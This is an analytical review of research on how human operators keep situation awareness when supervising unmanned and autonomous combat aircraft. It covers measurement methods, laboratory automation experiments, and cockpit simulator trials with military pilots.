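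Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, adds two difficulties. First, software that learns from data has no visible rules for an operator to study, and it may change, so an accurate understanding of one version can be wrong for the next. Second, people are poor judges of their own SA. An operator who knew that something was missing could look harder or delay the attack, but often nothing prompts them to.

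The original hypothesis of a falling slope seems sound for perception, Endsley's first level of SA, but unsound for the second and third levels wherever a person still has to judge the attack. The operator does not need to watch every object the sensors detect. *Autonomous Horizons* reports that people generally find it easier to stay aware when automation gathers information or carries out tasks than when it generates options and chooses among them. Generals approve attacks from a staff briefing, without looking at radar screens, and an aircraft could brief its operator in a similar way. But a general can ask the staff how they know something and can call another unit to check, so the aircraft's briefing is comparable only if its operator can do the same.

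### What the operator and the aircraft each need at each level

The table applies the arguments above to the launcher attack at each level of PACT, the six-level British scale. Its entries are inferences, since neither the scale's designers nor Endsley drew up such a list. The row for the lowest level also draws on *Situation Awareness in the Control of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Riley, Murphy and Endsley, 2006), which describes what people need to know when they drive a vehicle remotely. The final row covers an aircraft that has lost its data link.

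| Authority over the attack | What the human must know | What the machine must detect or work out |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Commanded: human does everything | The aircraft's position, actions and health, how the surroundings affect it, and everything relevant about the target | Its own position, fuel and faults |
| 1, At Call: machine advises if asked | The same, and when advice would be useful | Enough about the target to answer the question |
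| 2, Advisory: machine offers advice | The same, and what the advice is based on | Which objects deserve attention, and how certain each identification is |
| 3, In Support: human approves | What the target is, what is beside it, whether the track broke, and what the aircraft will do after approval | The target's identity and track, and any change after approval |
| 4, Direct Support: human can veto | The same as for approval, plus when each attack becomes impossible to stop | The same, and whether the warning reached the human |
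| 5, Automatic: human can interrupt | Beforehand, what the machine may attack and how it tends to fail; during the mission, whether its behaviour still fits the plan | Everything about the target and its surroundings on which the attack depends |
| No data link: nobody can intervene | All of this before launch, and how long the information will remain true | All of this, plus any change that would have led the commander to cancel |

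The machine's column grows, as Adams predicted, but the human's does not shrink in the same way. At level 4, the human needs the same knowledge as at level 3 but has less time to get it. At level 5, much of what the human needs to know concerns the machine's general behaviour rather than the particular target, and the human has to learn it before the mission. A table for navigation would fit the original hypothesis better, with very little left in the human's column at level 5.

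The last row is the most demanding for both. The planner cannot know in advance about a clinic that opens beside the launcher an hour after take-off, and the aircraft can take the clinic into account only if it can recognise one.

### Adding up what humans and machines know

McAree, Aitken and Veres (2018), in *Quantifying situation awareness for small unmanned aircraft*, tried to calculate how much awareness a human and a vehicle have together. They studied small civilian drones, which usually have to stay within the operator's sight. Regulators want flights beyond that range to be equally safe, which requires a way to compare the two kinds of flight.

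The first method is based on sets. The system needs four kinds of information: the drone's internal state, its position, the air around it (traffic, weather and airspace restrictions) and the ground below it. The system's total awareness is the union of what the vehicle and the humans have, so an item counts if any of them has it.

That method can conceal a serious weakness. When the drone is beyond sight, the operator's only source for its position is the drone's own report, so if satellite navigation fails, both lose the position at once. An operator who can see the drone would still know where it is. Before the failure, the operator and the drone each have the position in both cases, so the system appears to have a backup.

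An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 100 ambulances near possible targets. The aircraft's software detects any one of them with probability 0.9, and the operator with probability 0.8. If the two detect them independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.98

Of 100 ambulances, on average, both detect 72, only the software detects 18, only the operator detects 8, and neither detects 2. If the operator can see only what the software has picked out, the operator still finds 80 but no longer catches any that the software missed. The chance that at least one of them detects an ambulance then falls from 0.98 to 0.90.

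Even the 0.98 can be too high. If the operator has to approve the attack, the 18 ambulances that only the software detected are not protected unless a warning reaches the operator or the software stops the attack. Otherwise, the relevant figure is the operator's 0.8.

McAree and colleagues then replaced the sets with probabilities. In simplified notation, their formula for losing one item of information is:

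P(loss) = v + (1 − v) × [c × h₁ + (1 − c) × h₀]

Here *v* is the probability that the vehicle lacks the information, and *c* is the probability that the data link works. If the vehicle has the information, the human lacks it with probability *h₁* when the link works and *h₀* when it does not. Under this formula, a loss occurs if *either* the vehicle or the human lacks the information. This is much stricter than the union of sets, which requires only one of them to have it. The system now succeeds with 72 of the ambulances in the independent case and 80 in the dependent one. This reverses the ranking under the union, because dependence makes the vehicle and the human more likely to agree but less likely to catch what the other misses. A designer therefore has to decide first whether the system needs two independent looks or one shared picture, and approving an attack probably requires both.

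In their worked example, McAree and colleagues assumed that the link fails with probability 0.001. If it fails while the aircraft is within sight, the operator can usually manage without it, but if the aircraft is beyond sight, the operator knows nothing and *h₀* becomes 1. Adding up the risks for internal state, position and air traffic gives an upper limit of 0.00176 within sight and 0.0047 beyond it. The second figure is 2.67 times the first, which is an increase of 167 percent, not the 267 percent they report.

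The upper limit also exaggerates the difference. A failure of the single link removes all three kinds of information, but the sum counts that failure three times. Counting it once gives roughly 0.0027, about one and a half times the risk within sight. McAree and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies make their limit too cautious, and leave the correction to the designers of each aircraft.

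They suggest adding a second link, which on their assumptions would bring the risk back to about 0.0017 if it were independent of the first. In war, though, one jammer might block both links. The input probabilities are also all assumed, so the example is useful for finding the weak point in a design but does not show how safe any real drone is.

### When sensors leave too little awareness

McAree and colleagues did not specify how accurate information must be to count as adequate. Costello and Xu tried to find that threshold for one decision. They were motivated partly by an experimental helicopter that could deliver supplies to US Marines by itself. On at least two flights, a safety pilot had to take over because the helicopter's model of its surroundings was wrong and it was flying towards trees or dangerously close to them. The test team then made the helicopter wait before moving so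 that its computers had longer to process the sensor data, and saw no further problems with route planning.

Costello and Xu simulated an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft facing an approaching enemy. When the enemy is 20 nautical miles away, the aircraft should move away but continue its mission if possible, and at 10 nautical miles it should abandon the mission and escape. If the aircraft reacts too early, troops on the ground lose its support, and if it reacts too late, the enemy may shoot it down.

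The aircraft's radar and infrared sensor each measured the enemy's bearing, elevation and range, and software combined the six measurements into one track. Costello and Xu gave each measurement a typical error of 3, 5 or 7 (degrees for angles and nautical miles for range). They ran all 729 combinations and recorded how far the track was from the enemy's true position.

Four senior naval officers with experience of such decisions helped to set the limits on track error. The aircraft's awareness was good enough if the track was off by less than 800 metres at 20 nautical miles and less than 400 metres at 10. Costello and Xu then fitted equations that predict the track error from the six sensor errors and account for about 82 percent of its variation. In 25 further runs, the predictions were off by an average of 6 percent at the longer distance and 9 percent at the shorter one. Some missed by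 20 or 30 percent, but all of those overestimated the error, which is safer than underestimating it. To leave a margin, Costello and Xu required predicted errors below 727 metres at the longer distance and 363 metres at the shorter one.

With all six sensor errors set to 5, the equations give a track error of about 582 metres at 20 nautical miles, which is acceptable, and about 443 metres at 10, which is not. The aircraft therefore has enough awareness to decide when to move away but not enough to decide when to escape. A certificate that an aircraft "has SA" would hide the fact that awareness is adequate only for a particular decision.

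Every run of the experiment used the same sequence of random draws, scaled up or down, so the 729 runs are much less varied than they appear. This may explain why larger errors in the radar's range went with slightly *smaller* track errors. Costello and Xu recommend repeating the simulation with fresh random draws and then testing a real system in flight.

The task was also easier than most combat decisions. The enemy flew straight towards the aircraft, and nobody had to identify it as an enemy. The simulation measured only whether the software had the right position, so it is weak evidence about comprehension. An equivalent test for the launcher would need a limit for mistaken identity as well as for distance, and four officers might find that much harder to agree on.

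### How much time awareness takes

A person may be able to get all the necessary information but not have time to use it. Suppose eight aircraft are approaching a fighter and its collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) from 60 kilometres away, at a closing speed of 500 metres a second. They will arrive in 120 seconds, but the pilot needs 20 seconds to review the evidence on each one, or 160 seconds for all eight. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the time the pilot spends flying the fighter.

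A pilot **approving each attack** can review six of the eight before they arrive. In practice the deadline is earlier, because a missile needs time to reach its target. If the last useful shot is at 20 kilometres, the pilot has only 80 seconds, enough to review four. To review all eight before that point, the pilot would have to detect them at 100 kilometres, share the work with a second person or cut each review to 10 seconds. A second person would need access to the same evidence. Shorter reviews are safe only if the software presents the evidence well enough that nothing important is lost.

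Delay makes this harder. *Autonomous Horizons* mentions lags of two seconds or more in controlling remote aircraft. If a target is moving at 500 metres a second, an operator with a two-second lag sees it a kilometre from where it is now, unless the display corrects for the lag. That is more than the 800 metres Costello and Xu's officers would tolerate, though in a different situation.

**Approving the group** is much faster. The pilot might spend 20 seconds establishing what the formation is and another 20 checking that all eight aircraft belong to it, which leaves 40 seconds before the last useful shot. But the pilot needs a reason to believe that one decision is right for all eight. If each identification has a 95 percent chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all eight are correct is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent. About one approval in three would cover at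 least one aircraft that the software had misidentified. If the errors have a common cause, such as an outdated signal library, they may affect fewer groups but more aircraft in each. The approval also has to list the eight tracks rather than refer to "the formation", because otherwise it might extend to a friendly aircraft that flies into the area a minute later.

A pilot who holds a veto takes just as long to review each aircraft as one who must approve each attack, so 80 seconds is still enough to examine only four properly. If approval is required, the CCA does not fire at the other four and they may get through, whereas if the pilot has only a veto, the CCA attacks them although nobody has reviewed the evidence. Choosing between the two rules therefore largely means choosing which of these errors to risk, and the choice matters most when the pilot is busiest. If all eight veto windows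 opened together and lasted only 20 seconds, the pilot could examine one aircraft and the CCA would attack the other seven by default.

The National Academies review accepts that people on the loop cannot be expected to catch individual errors before they happen when automation works very fast or handles large volumes of data. They may still be able to switch the automation off or change how it behaves, but for this they need to notice a pattern across several attacks. A pilot who notices that the CCA has just fired at a decoy may be too late to stop that missile, but can order the CCA to hold fire before it shoots at the next decoy.

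## Laboratory experiments on automation and operator awareness

Psychologists have spent decades testing whether people lose awareness as machines take over their work. Volunteers usually manage something simple on a desktop computer, such as coloured boxes or simulated drones, while the experimenter varies how much the computer does. The results don't fit the theory neatly. In one of the founding experiments, people understood their task better when the computer made the choices, but at one of the levels of automation where it did so, they recovered badly when it failed.

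### Measuring what an operator knows

Nobody can observe awareness directly, so experimenters mostly measure it by asking questions. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which dates from 1988, the experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator what is going on. The experimenter then scores the answers against the true state of the simulation at that moment.

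Suppose the simulation freezes while an operator is supervising two CCA and watching four contacts. The scoring below follows *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, and the score for a numerical answer falls in proportion to its error, reaching 0 at 10 nautical miles or 60 seconds. The questions and tolerances are invented for this example.

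| Level | Question | Answer | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many missiles does the second CCA have? | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Perception | How far is the nearest contact from the first CCA? | 46 nautical miles | 50 nautical miles | 0.6 |
| Comprehension | Which of contacts A to D are hostile? | A and B | A only | 0.75 |
| Projection | How soon can the nearest contact fire at the first CCA? | 120 seconds | 72 seconds | 0.2 |

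The operator scores 0.8 for perception, 0.75 for comprehension and 0.2 for projection. This operator understands the current situation well but expects two minutes of safety when only 72 seconds remain. The average of the three scores, 0.58, hides the mistake most likely to lose an aircraft. Scores also depend on the tolerances the experimenter chooses. If errors of up to 120 seconds were allowed, the same answer about timing would earn 0.6. A SAGAT score therefore means little by itself and is most useful for comparing two conditions with the same questions.

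In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks questions without freezing the task, and records both the answers and the time they take. A quick, correct answer suggests that the operator knew the fact or knew where to find it, which is often enough in practice. But answering is extra work, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that a question can direct the operator's attention to the information being tested.

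With the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate themselves after the task. They judge how much attention the situation demanded, how much they could supply and how well they understood what was happening. The usual score is:

understanding − (demand − supply)

The operator in the example might rate understanding at 6 out of 7, demand at 4 and supply at 5. The resulting score is 7, well above the middle of a scale that runs from −5 to 13. This differs from the SAGAT result because the operator doesn't know that the timing was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues add that people tend to rate their awareness highly when a trial went well, and to forget the periods when they lost track of the situation. Self-ratings probably measure confidence as much as knowledge.

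Critics also object that SAGAT may test memory more than awareness, because an operator who can look up a fuel level at any time has little reason to memorise it. *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface* (Bogg, 2021) reports three air traffic control experiments in which participants performed well and made good decisions but got strangely low SAGAT scores. Bogg concluded that decision quality might be a better measure of awareness.

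Operators' decisions about whether to approve attacks are a poor measure of their awareness. If software identifies 95 targets out of 100 correctly, an operator who approves everything without looking makes the right decision 95 times. Researchers can infer awareness from decisions only in the other five cases, so the most informative experiments are those in which the automation sometimes fails.

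### Thirty students and ten levels of automation

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested people on a task resembling a very simple air defence game. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a display at different speeds, and participants had to eliminate them before they reached it. There were always too many to eliminate, so participants had to set priorities.

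Kaber and Endsley (1997) describe ten levels of automation in an earlier report of the experiment, *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. The levels divide four functions between person and computer: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The person did everything at level 1 and the computer did everything at level 10. At level 3, the person chose targets and queued them for the computer to process. At level 9, the computer planned, chose and acted while the person supervised.

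Thirty university students each completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, and each failure left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze three times for SAGAT questions.

Comprehension differed significantly between levels of automation, but perception and projection did not. Students understood the task's priorities and progress better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer selected the targets or helped to, than at any other level, including manual control. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to workload, because students who had to plan, choose and monitor had less time to take in what was on the screen.

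After the automation failed, students took longer to regain control, and then dealt with fewer targets, if they had been working at level 3 or level 8, where they queued targets in advance. This happened at level 8 even though students had shown good comprehension while the automation worked. Kaber and Endsley think the students at these two levels were concentrating on future targets and ignoring the failure.

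The experiment had only 60 awareness trials for ten levels. If they were spread evenly, each level had six, so a real difference in perception or projection could easily have gone undetected.

Kaber and Endsley use these results to explain the *out-of-the-loop problem*, the loss of awareness and readiness in people who supervise an automatic system rather than operate it. They describe four symptoms: people miss changes they should react to, trust the computer too much, lose track of what the system is doing, and forget how to do the job by hand. One of their examples is a Boeing 747 over the Pacific in the 1980s. An engine gradually lost power, and the autopilot compensated so well that the pilot noticed nothing until it reached its limit. The aircraft then fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

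Recovery in an unmanned combat aircraft often means stopping an attack that has already begun, or identifying a target from pictures because the software has failed to, and seldom means taking over the controls. In both cases the operator must first notice that something is wrong, which the students at levels 3 and 8 seem to have been slow to do.

### Consent, exception and the wrong target

Experiments with several simulated aircraft are more relevant to the choice between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. The researchers call it *management by consent* when the computer proposes an action and waits for approval, and *management by exception* when it acts unless the operator objects.

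Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared both arrangements with manual control in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002). Twelve participants supervised one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft that were searching for targets. The computer's suggestions were always right for some participants and right 95 percent of the time for the others, and participants were not told which group they were in. They performed clearly better under management by consent than under either alternative. Participants also rated their own awareness, and the effect of the automation level on those ratings depended on the number of aircraft and the reliability of the suggestions.

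*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports a later experiment in which each operator managed four highly autonomous armed aircraft attacking a list of targets under time pressure. The experiment compared four levels of computer support. Management by exception, in which the computer acts unless the operator vetoes it, did best on several measures, but it also led to more cases in which an aircraft destroyed a friendly target by mistake.

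The results of the two experiments can be reconciled. Management by exception, in which the operator has only a veto, saves time because the aircraft never waits for an answer, and an experiment that rewards speed will show that benefit. The harm occurs only when the computer is wrong and the operator fails to object. Management by exception can therefore get the best result on a single performance score even though it leads to more of the wrong people being killed.

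Failing to object to a mistaken attack may be a case of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The bias can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. With a veto, it is hard to tell bias from lack of time, because an operator who trusted the computer and one who was looking at another aircraft both do nothing, and the friendly target is destroyed. Management by consent distinguishes the two causes, because an overloaded operator leaves the request unanswered while a biased one approves it.

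More help from the computer did not always improve results. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, operators performed worst at a level of automation where the computer predicted when they would be overloaded and suggested remedies. Operators who saw these predictions tried to perfect the whole schedule for all four aircraft instead of dealing with the next few minutes, and became overwhelmed. The predictions were accurate but distracted operators from the present, much as queuing targets had distracted Endsley and Kaber's students.

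Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long aircraft waited for their operator. Some waiting was unavoidable because the operator was busy giving instructions or had a queue of requests. But most of the waiting happened because the operator had not realised that an aircraft needed anything.

Delays in noticing that an aircraft needs attention reduce the number one operator can control. For example, suppose each aircraft can manage alone for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention. The operator can attend to five others while the first flies alone, so the limit is 5/1 + 1 = 6 aircraft. If every aircraft also waits a minute for the operator to notice it, the limit falls to 5/2 + 1 = 3.5. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell added realistic waiting times to a model of this kind. The predicted number of aircraft per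 operator fell by up to 67 percent, mainly because of lost awareness. Management by exception removes much of the queuing, but lost awareness still cut the prediction by 36 percent, which would reduce a team of ten aircraft to about six.

### When automation helps awareness and when it harms it

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. It ranked the automation in each by how much it did, using the four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. With more automation, operators performed better in routine conditions and, less consistently, had a lower workload. They also had lower situational awareness and performed worse when the automation failed.

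The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In combat aircraft, software that proposes an attack on a launcher is therefore riskier than software that only labels the object "launcher", even if a person still has to approve the attack. Endsley made a similar distinction a year later in *Autonomous Horizons*.

Some evidence, however, suggests that automation can improve operators' awareness. The students in Endsley and Kaber's experiment understood more when the computer selected the targets. Ernst and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis of 27 papers on controlling drone swarms, in which Hocraffer and Nam concluded that more automation of the swarm seemed to improve both workload and awareness.

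Automation's effect on awareness probably depends on how busy the operator would be without it. Endsley and Kaber's students had more boxes than they could handle, and nobody can steer every drone in a swarm individually. Automation gave these people time to take in the wider situation. A person who supervises one reliable machine already has that time, and automation removes the main reason to pay attention. If this explanation is right, the same automation may increase the awareness of an operator with eight aircraft and reduce that of an operator with one. The gain would probably be in following the mission as a whole, since that is what the students were asked about, and would not necessarily extend to knowing whether the software has identified a particular target correctly.

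### Asking before taking over

Researchers have recently studied how a machine should take over tasks and what it should show the operator more than how much it should do. Vogl and colleagues tested 24 qualified Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. The aviators responded to warning lights, kept a moving circle on a target, answered radio calls and managed fuel, all at the same time on a desktop simulation. When a model predicted that they had too much to do, automation became available for one of the tasks. When it predicted that they had too little, they were supposed to take a task back. The automation was roughly 80 percent reliable.

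In the *voluntary* condition, a switch changed colour as a suggestion, and the aviator decided whether to hand over the task. In the *forced* condition, the computer took tasks and returned them by itself. Vogl and colleagues also varied the computer's transparency, meaning how much its display revealed about what it was doing and why. The transparent version had a panel with the aviator's estimated workload and the thresholds for automating a task, and the opaque version had only the switches. Each aviator spent ten minutes in every combination, with these average results:

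| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, tested (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension, tested (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection, tested (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Understanding, self-rated (1–7) | 4.46 | 4.22 | 4.33 | 4.43 |

Comprehension was much better when the computer asked first. The aviators also did better on the radio task, averaging about 69 percent after voluntary handoffs and 44 percent after forced ones. Perception was slightly worse with voluntary handoffs, perhaps because considering each suggestion took attention away from the tasks.

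The comprehension gain may be smaller than it appears, because one of the questions asked which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and people who have just flipped a switch themselves will naturally remember it. This knowledge is useful to an operator, but it differs from understanding why the computer proposed the change.

The aviators' own ratings did not show these effects. With an opaque display, they rated their understanding slightly higher under forced handoffs, although their tested comprehension was lower. The difference in ratings was too small to be statistically reliable, so a designer who relied on the ratings would have concluded that the type of handoff made no difference to awareness.

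Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default for Army aircraft, but they make a sound case only for the voluntary handoffs. They argue that transparency raised workload and weakened comprehension and projection, yet their averages support only the claim about comprehension. With the transparent display, aviators were far better at projection, multitasked more efficiently (about 0.80 against 0.63) and responded slightly better to the warning lights. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the multitasking and warning-light scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and they may then have misread them, which would explain their conclusion about workload. It cannot explain their conclusion about projection, because they did not reverse those scores.

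Another limitation is that the panel showed when the computer would take over a task, but not the evidence behind the computer's judgments. An operator approving an attack needs to know why the software classified an object as a launcher. Even a correct result about the panel would therefore be weak evidence about that kind of transparency.

In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) tested how a second source of information affects operators. Their 33 participants watched simulated missions in which an unmanned ground vehicle carried supplies while a drone scouted ahead. In half of the cases, the drone's information conflicted with the vehicle's own sensors. Participants were more likely to take manual control in those cases but did not take significantly longer to decide.

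This suggests a remedy for automation bias, since people can question a machine more easily when something else contradicts it. But a conflict in half the cases would make anyone suspicious. On a real mission, conflicts might be rare, and many would be false alarms because the scene may change between the drone's pass and the vehicle's arrival.

Andersson and Othman also compared a vehicle that asked the operator to take over at difficult moments with one that made all the decisions. People felt more responsible when the vehicle asked, but did not report more mental workload. Their estimates of how much they relied on the drone's view closely matched recordings of their eye movements. Even if people are poor judges of what they missed, they may therefore be fairly good at judging where they looked.

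### Students, short sessions and no lethal stakes

A ten-minute trial is long enough to distract an operator but too short for manual skills to fade or for trust to build as it would over months of good results. Failures are also much more frequent in the laboratory. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, the automation failed three times in ten minutes. If an operator in service saw one launcher per four-hour patrol and the software misidentified one in 200, the operator would encounter a mistake about once every 800 flying hours. Laboratory participants expect failures more than this operator would, so short experiments probably underestimate automation bias in service.

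Using students may have the opposite effect. Students who learned a game that morning lack the checklists, practice with emergencies and colleagues that a trained crew can rely on. Vogl and colleagues avoided part of this problem by recruiting aviators, but the aviators were playing an unfamiliar desktop game. Experiments with military pilots commanding simulated aircraft are better evidence on this point.

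The effect of lethal stakes is harder to guess. An operator who knows that a mistake could kill a family might check every identification twice, but might check less if they believe a launcher is about to fire on friendly troops. No ethical experiment can reproduce either pressure, and the friendly targets that operators failed to save in the 2005 experiment were simulated.

For these reasons, the experiments are better at showing which of two arrangements is riskier than at predicting how often either would go wrong. Management by exception produced more attacks on friendly targets than the alternatives under the same conditions, and that comparison should be taken seriously. However, the number of such attacks in a ten- or thirty-minute game cannot be used to estimate how many would occur in a war.

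## Cockpit simulator trials with pilots commanding unmanned aircraft

A pilot who commands unmanned aircraft from a cockpit also has to fly and fight, and desktop experiments reproduce this combination of tasks poorly. Since the 2000s, researchers in Britain, Germany, France and the United States have studied it, mostly in simulators and mostly with military pilots. The pilots usually coped with the work. It is less clear whether they understood the attacks made under their command, because most trials measured workload or trust and few tested awareness.

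### One crew and several aircraft

After trials with human operators in a detailed simulation, QinetiQ flight-tested its software agents and variable-autonomy interface in 2007. According to FlightGlobal's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial*, the pilot of a Tornado fighter with a modified cockpit managed three simulated UCAVs and a BAC One-Eleven, a former airliner that stood in for a fourth. The pilot prioritised the targets and authorised the attacks, while the agents divided up the work and reorganised the team as the mission progressed.

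This demonstration showed that one person in a fast jet could direct four aircraft and still approve attacks. It tested only one arrangement, so it is not evidence that four is a safe number or that approval works better than a veto. QinetiQ and BAE Systems have since returned to the idea under a British programme called Project Hera. In 2025 they tested controlling drones from a simulated Eurofighter Typhoon, and Janes reported that real flights were expected in 2026. Most of the features that BAE Systems said it had validated were technical, such as connectivity over military data links, but they also included the pilot's interface.

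In a US Army study, *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment*, Durbin and Hicks (2009) observed ten Apache pilots on ten escort missions in a simulator. The pilots worked in crews of two, with one drone. The pilot in the rear seat flew the helicopter, while the copilot-gunner in the front watched the drone's video, steered its camera and could also direct its flight.

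The crews rated their workload on the Bedford scale, which runs from 1 (insignificant) to 10 (the pilot gives up the task). Gunners averaged 2.6 and pilots 2.9. Two experienced Apache pilots who watched every mission gave much higher ratings, 4.9 for the gunners and 4.3 for the pilots. The Army wanted a rating no higher than 5, which the observers' rating for the gunners only just met. Durbin and Hicks suggest that the observers noticed mistakes the crews did not know they were making.

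Awareness followed a similar pattern. On a longer form of SART, which has a wider range of scores, gunners rated their awareness at an average of 24.0 with the drone and 18.4 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the figure without the drone was the crews' estimate for comparable missions. Crews said the drone's view from above helped them find targets sooner, and they reported high awareness of where the enemy was. Yet several times they flew close to or over the targets, or fired missiles outside the permitted limits.

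An eye tracker showed that gunners spent 49 percent of the time looking at the drone's video and only 6 percent looking outside. The drone probably wasn't the reason they looked outside so little, because in the single mission flown without one, the gunner looked outside 2 percent of the time and spent 78 percent on the display for the helicopter's own sensor. The gunner could do this because the pilot in the other seat looked outside about three-quarters of the time, but a single-seat fighter has no second crew member to keep watch.

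Even with a second person aboard, gunners occasionally neglected tasks. They missed radio calls, let the helicopter's sensor drift to the end of its travel, or asked for control of the drone's flight and then did not take it because they were busy. The last lapse is worrying for CCA because others might assume that the gunner had taken control.

### Permission to attack within an area

The most complete trial with fast-jet pilots took place at the Institute of Flight Systems of the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. Eight serving German Air Force pilots trained for two days, then each flew six missions from take-off to landing. They sat in a generic fighter cockpit inside a projection dome and commanded several UCAVs, and in some missions also a swarm of about ten small, cheap drones. The pilots assigned tasks, and software on the UCAVs planned the routes and operated the sensors and weapons.

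Each pilot flew three scenarios of increasing difficulty, twice each, with a different mix of aircraft each time. The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire about how demanding a task was. Average workload ranged from about 30 percent in the easiest scenario to 49 percent in the hardest, and no pilot reported feeling overwhelmed. All the missions succeeded, although pilots twice came closer to enemy interceptors than their rules allowed.

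In the middle scenario, a UCAV needed 225 seconds to search the target area, while the swarm covered 97 percent of it in 45 seconds. Adding the swarm more than doubled the number of aircraft but left average workload at 36.5 percent, probably because the swarm appeared to the pilot as a single team member that took one order. Workload seems to depend more on how many units a pilot has to instruct than on how many aircraft are flying.

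In the hardest scenario, pilots had to suppress a belt of air defences so that other aircraft could pass. In one version, the pilot could assign each UCAV an area in which it chose and attacked missile sites by itself. In the other, a swarm of decoys provoked the defences into revealing themselves. Average workload was lower in the first version (41.8 percent, compared with 49.0 percent), and enemy search radars detected the team for less time (565 seconds, compared with 1,250).

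After the missions with the area permission, however, six of the eight pilots could not say how many missile systems there had been or what type they were. The researchers concluded that raising the UCAVs' autonomy had reduced workload but also reduced transparency.

This is the most striking awareness result from these trials, but it is only suggestive. A question after landing tests memory as well as awareness, and the researchers gave no matching figure for the decoy version, so how much of the loss autonomy caused is unknown. A pilot who has approved attacks on every missile site in a valley may also have little reason to count them. But the count matters if a UCAV attacks a fifth "site" in a valley that held four, because a pilot who has lost count won't notice that one attack was a mistake.

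The British COMPACT trials of 2017 tested another way to spare people routine decisions, using written policies to set when an aircraft had to consult a human. A policy might let an aircraft attack a known type of radar in open desert but require it to refer any target within a kilometre of a building to the pilot. The pilot would then have more time for doubtful cases. However, the aircraft can refer a doubtful case only if it recognises it as doubtful, so tests of such a system need to count the cases it should have referred but did not.

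### Watching an autopilot that fights

Under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), software flies the pilot's own fighter in a dogfight, leaving the pilot free to manage the wider battle. The pilot has to decide how closely to watch the software. One aim of the programme was to match pilots' trust to what the software can do. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, SoarTech led the first phase of work that estimated trust from physiological data and from how pilots used the system. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory took part.

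How closely a pilot should watch the software probably changes from moment to moment. In the Iowa master's thesis *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) investigated which phases of a dogfight raise the pilot's workload while the software flies. The possible causes included the distance between the two aircraft, their relative positions and the information on the cockpit displays.

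Suppose a pilot checks the autopilot for two seconds in every ten. An error that begins while the pilot is looking elsewhere goes unseen for four seconds on average. If the fighters are closing at 400 metres a second, they get 1.6 kilometres closer in that time. That delay may be harmless when they are 30 kilometres apart but could be fatal at two kilometres. A pilot who watched the autopilot constantly would catch the error but have no time for other tasks.

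Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention. Pilots experienced live combat manoeuvres in which software appeared to be in control, though the autonomy was simulated. Meanwhile, they worked on other tasks related to the fight, with and without the aid. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked, how they moved their heads, how well they did the tasks, and their workload and trust. With the aid, performance and trust rose and workload fell.

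That combination is encouraging, because aids often improve performance by giving people more to do. But it doesn't show whether the pilots were safer. They could have done better on the other tasks because they watched the autopilot at better moments, or because they watched it less. More trust is an improvement only if the autopilot is trustworthy. The most useful measure would be how quickly pilots caught a dangerous manoeuvre with and without the aid. Gaze cannot replace that measure, because a pilot can look at a display and misunderstand it.

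The experiment compared two ways of supporting a pilot rather than several levels of autonomy, and monitoring the flying is a different task from approving a shot. Pilots inside the aircraft can feel it turn and see the horizon move. Someone commanding a CCA from 50 miles away would get neither cue, so an attention aid might be more valuable there but harder to design.

### When the recommendations are wrong

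The simulator company CAE ran the trial that most resembles a pilot deciding what CCA should attack. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, recruited 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with almost no flying experience. Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes in an F-16 simulator, using a tablet in the cockpit to command four CCA against enemy air defences.

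Each mission contained five radar contacts, some real targets and others decoys. Software combined readings from the CCAs' sensors into a confidence score for each contact. Participants were to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack. They could also open the readings from each CCA to check the combined score. After each decision, they saw a message showing whether they had been right.

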